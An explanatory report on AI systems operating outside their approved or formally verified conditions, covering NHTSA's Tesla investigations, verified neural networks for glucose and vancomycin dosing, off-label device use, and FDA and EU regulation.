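In April 2025, Tesla announced that a method it calls direct photon counting had eliminated the loss of vision from glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars, and has asked the company for the test results and an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

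NHTSA has so far required Tesla to provide information but not to change its cars. The case is now an engineering analysis, which NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including the data on individual crashes. The answer about conditions the system cannot recognise was still due on 12 August.

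In a separate investigation opened in October 2025, NHTSA is examining whether Full Self-Driving gives drivers enough warning or time to respond when it behaves unexpectedly, for instance by moving into an oncoming lane. The agency will also examine how well the system detects traffic signals and lane markings.

In a less serious case, NHTSA accepted better monitoring as part of the solution. It closed an inquiry into Summon, a feature that lets owners move their cars around car parks by phone, after Tesla released six updates to help the cars detect blocked cameras. Further updates helped the cars miss fewer blockages in wet and snowy conditions, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*. Summon operates over short distances, and nearly all the crashes caused only minor property damage.

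## Medical device rules when use departs from the approved conditions

A car usually leaves its operating domain by accident, for example when it drives into fog. A doctor may also deliberately use a medical device on a kind of patient it wasn't approved for, often for good reasons.

Regulators approve a device for an *intended use*, which describes what the device does, for which patients, in what setting and often with what equipment. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina to detect more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can lead to blindness. The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs taken with the Topcon NW400 camera.

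### Intended use and the verified domain

An intended use describes patients and clinics, whereas a verified domain is a set of network inputs. Limits on pixel values therefore reveal few departures from the approved use:

| Departure from IDx-DR's approved use | Would limits on pixel values reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The patient is 15 years old. | no |
| A doctor has already diagnosed retinopathy. | no |
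| The clinic uses another camera. | only if its pictures are unusually bright, dark or coloured |
| The doctor takes a negative result to mean that the eye is healthy. | no, because the picture is the same |

Most proofs about medical images, like the earlier ones about photographs, have been local, meaning that each covers only small changes to one image. MathWorks, for example, has demonstrated its verifier on a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose a verifier proves that the network's answer for one X-ray stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1% of the brightness range. If a new machine brightens the ribs by 5% of that range, the proof doesn't cover its image of the same chest.

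A developer could run the verifier again on each new patient's X-ray. This would show whether the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the image, but not whether the answer is right. If the network misses pneumonia in the original X-ray, a successful proof means that it also misses the pneumonia in every slightly altered version the proof covers.

### Proofs about drug doses

Drug dosing suits verification better, because the inputs are a few numbers with medical meanings. Most of this work concerns the *artificial pancreas*, a system for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, a controller chooses a dose of insulin, and a pump delivers it. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre).

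Too much insulin can cause a coma or death. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin, but it can't remove what is already in the body, which keeps working for seven hours or more. A monitor that raises the alarm after an overdose may therefore be too late to prevent harm.

Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, tested networks that predict glucose. If everything else stays the same, more insulin should lower the prediction. Networks with ordinary training broke this rule despite their high accuracy, probably because people often take a large dose just before a meal, which then raises their glucose. A network that receives data on doses but not on meals can learn that insulin raises glucose. A controller that relied on such a network might give insulin to someone whose glucose was already dangerously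 low.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the network's properties would hold in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022). The network predicts the next half hour of glucose from 36 numbers recording the past hour's glucose, insulin and meals. Its typical error was only 3 mg/dL, but every property the team checked failed over the full range of the data. Some held over smaller input ranges. For example, the verifier proved that a meal of a certain size always pushes the prediction above 200 mg/dL if all twelve past glucose readings are exactly 180, but the property failed when the readings could vary between 180 and 183.

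The data came from 20 simulated patients, none of them elderly or heavier than 118 kg. The network's 36 inputs for a patient who weighs 130 kg can still all lie inside a verified box, because weight is not one of them. The theorem about the network's predictions would then hold for this patient, but the predictions might be wrong.

Controllers that use such networks have mostly been tested rather than formally verified. In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan built a controller that predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. One network predicts the average, and others predict upper and lower bounds that the true glucose should rarely cross. The controller looks for doses that keep all of these predictions within limits. If it can't find any, it relaxes some of the limits, and as a last resort it returns to the patient's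 normal background dose or stops the pump.

In simulations of seven to nine hours, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 93% of the time when an established mathematical model simulated the patient, and 69% of the time when the simulator was a second neural network, trained on the same overnight records as the controller's own. Dutta and colleagues note that predictions can become inconsistent when inputs are far from the training data, and this inconsistency triggers the fallback. But the networks' predictions could also be consistent and all be wrong.

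*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a network that chooses the insulin dose itself, tested on a simplified linear model of the patient. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward, though 1,000 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that a controller using fixed formulas instead of a network keeps glucose within the chosen limits indefinitely, without any input about when the patient eats. Their patient model has three equations, for glucose, insulin in the blood and the delayed effect of that insulin. At the upper limit, the available insulin action has to lower glucose faster than the largest permitted meal raises it. At the lower limit, the controller has stopped dosing insulin, so the body's own regulation has to outweigh the effect of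 the insulin still active.

The proof assumes that the patient's metabolism, the meals and the errors in the controller's estimates all stay within known bounds. Singh and colleagues set the bound on the estimation errors at three standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, about 0.27% would exceed that bound. With a reading every five minutes, the assumption would fail for about five readings a week. The model also has a term for meals, which raise glucose, but none for exercise, which can lower it.

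### A verified network for antibiotics

The clearest example of a verified domain that describes patients comes from a different drug. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, verified a network that chooses a dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, every 12 hours. Its input box covers:

- ages from 18 to 89
- weights from 50 to 100 kg
- temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C
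- white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre
- drug concentrations from zero to the safe limit.

Let c be the concentration when the network chooses a dose D. In the team's model, the dose adds at most

(D/V) × r^(−1/(r−1))

to the concentration, where V is the volume the drug spreads through, and r is how fast the body absorbs the drug divided by how fast it removes it. The verifier checks that c plus this peak never exceeds the safe limit. A second proof extends the result to any number of doses. By the time of each new dose, the earlier ones have passed their peaks, so their combined concentration can only fall. If one dose is safe, the next one is too.

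A patient who weighs 110 kg is outside the box, and software could easily detect this because weight is an input. A change in kidney function is harder to detect because the verifier checks the network for particular values of V and the two rates, which are not inputs. Suppose r is 4, the safe limit is 20 units and the current concentration is 10. The network may choose a dose that adds exactly 10. If the patient's kidneys then fail and the body removes the drug at half the assumed rate, r becomes 8 and the same dose adds 11.8. The concentration reaches 21.8, although every input was inside the box.

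The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug. Hospitals normally give vancomycin by drip for serious infections, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The safety property limits only overdoses, so a network that gave every patient almost no vancomycin would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues say they did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because they built it to demonstrate the method.

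### Off-label use and responsibility

Using a device outside its approved indications is called *off-label* use. In the United States, federal law generally leaves this decision to the practitioner. The FDA controls what a company may sell and how the company may promote it, but does not regulate the practice of medicine. A doctor may therefore lawfully choose to use a retinal scanner approved only for adults on a teenager, which makes the proof's premise about age false.

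The maker's claim remains true for the approved patients, but it doesn't support a result for a patient outside that group. Even if the network is equally accurate in another group, the chance that a positive result is correct can change. In its main trial, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. About 24% of the participants had the condition, so about three in four positive results would be correct in a similar group, compared with about one in three in a group where only 5% have it.

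The doctor is responsible for the decision to use the device. Off-label use is not automatically negligent, and a US court would usually ask whether a competent doctor might have done the same. A hospital may be responsible for its staff's actions and for how it introduced the device. The maker can still be liable for a defect or for failing to warn of a known danger. The FDA can also act against a company that promotes an unapproved use.

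FDA approval can protect a device's maker from some lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a doctor had inflated a balloon catheter in a patient's heart artery to 10 atmospheres, although the label gave a limit of 8 and advised against using the device in arteries like this patient's. The balloon burst. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that the patient could not sue Medtronic under state law over the catheter's design and labelling, because the FDA had approved the device through its strictest process. Makers have much less protection when the FDA clears a device because it resembles an existing one, which is how most AI devices reach the market.

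National law governs most questions about a doctor's liability in the EU. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. A maker that knows hospitals often scan teenagers would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable.

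### What the FDA expects after approval

The FDA's most developed tool for AI, the *predetermined change control plan*, covers changes to the device. In the plan, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final but not legally binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission.

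The maker of a retinal scanner could use such a plan to add a second camera. The maker would specify in advance how many patients it will photograph with the new camera and how accurate the results must be. But a plan covers only the maker's own changes, so it doesn't apply when a hospital buys a different camera or starts scanning children.

In January 2025, the FDA also published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft marked "not for implementation" that proposes broader advice on AI devices, from design to monitoring in use. Its appendices include an example model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it works. The final version is on the FDA's B-list of guidance it will publish if resources allow.

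In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency asked how people detect and manage performance drift, including changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The request created no new duties, but it concerns the right problem, because a device's accuracy can change at a new hospital even if its software stays the same.

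### The EU's device rules and the AI Act

Under EU law, a device's *intended purpose* is the use its maker specifies in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. After a device goes on sale, the Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to keep collecting data on its quality, performance and safety. The maker must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

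The regulation deals with off-label use more directly than the FDA's tools for AI. Makers' clinical follow-up plans must include ways to identify systematic misuse or off-label use and to check whether the intended purpose is still correct. If many clinics use a scanner intended for adults on teenagers, the maker should find out and respond, for example by studying its use on teenagers or strengthening the warning. The rule depends on clinics recording such use, because a photograph does not reliably show the patient's age.

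The EU's AI Act adds further duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Makers will have to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use data that suit the places and people the system is meant for
- build in automatic logs and human oversight
- show that the system is accurate and robust enough
- monitor it after sale.

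Hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, which seems to leave less room for off-label use than US law does. The Act does not require a formal proof.

These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management.

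The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, presents the changes as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*, lists the removal of overlapping rules among the main points of the deal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the law still demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Medical Device Regulation already requires makers to monitor their devices, which reduces the delay's effect on patients.

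### Images that a device refuses

Retinal screening systems have a built-in monitor that checks each photograph and blocks the result if the quality is too poor. A person, usually an eye specialist, then takes over. This protects patients from a result based on a blurred picture, but it does not check whether the system is being used as intended.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the main trial of IDx-DR at ten primary-care sites in the United States. The system gave a result for 819 of the 852 participants whose eyes human experts could grade, and no result for the other 33 (about 4%). Staff could retake a poor photograph and, if that failed, use drops to widen the pupils. Almost a quarter of participants needed the drops.

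Google's own system had more trouble in eleven Thai clinics, where it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) in the first six months (Beede and colleagues, 2020). Some clinics took the photographs in rooms they could not darken properly. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought were readable, and slow internet connections caused further delays.

The American rate is per patient, after retakes and eye drops, while the Thai rate is per image. If each Thai patient had one picture per eye, between 21% and 42% of patients had at least one picture refused, depending on how often both pictures were refused together. Even allowing for this difference in measurement, the Thai clinics clearly had far more refusals to deal with.

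Under the study's original rules, patients with refused images had to see a specialist. For some, this meant a long journey and a day without pay, even though their eyes might have been healthy. Google later changed the procedure so that specialists first reviewed the refused images and the patients' records.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) then tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. It detected 91.4% of sight-threatening retinopathy cases. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of suspected disease, poor eyesight or images that the system could not grade. Specialists therefore still had a lot of work to do, although this figure does not measure how often the system refused to grade an image.

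Many people referred to a specialist do not go. In a trial at Johns Hopkins, Wolf and colleagues (2024) studied 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21, most or all of them younger than the adults for whom the FDA had authorised IDx-DR. Everyone offered the automated examination during a clinic visit completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. The trial is a good argument for studying use outside the approved population, and it shows that refusing such use can leave many patients without a timely eye examination.

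Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have serious retinopathy. The device gives no result for 20% of patients and detects 90% of the cases among the rest. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the device gives a result for 80 of the people who have it and misses 8 of them. The other 20 need to see a specialist. If only 22% of them go, about 16 remain undiagnosed, twice as many as the device misses.

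The real harm could be greater, because cataracts and small pupils make eyes harder to photograph and are more common in older people. The maker could accept poorer photographs, but the network would probably make more mistakes. Darker rooms, eye drops and a same-day review by a human expert would reduce the harm without lowering the standard, though a clinic with few staff may not be able to provide them.
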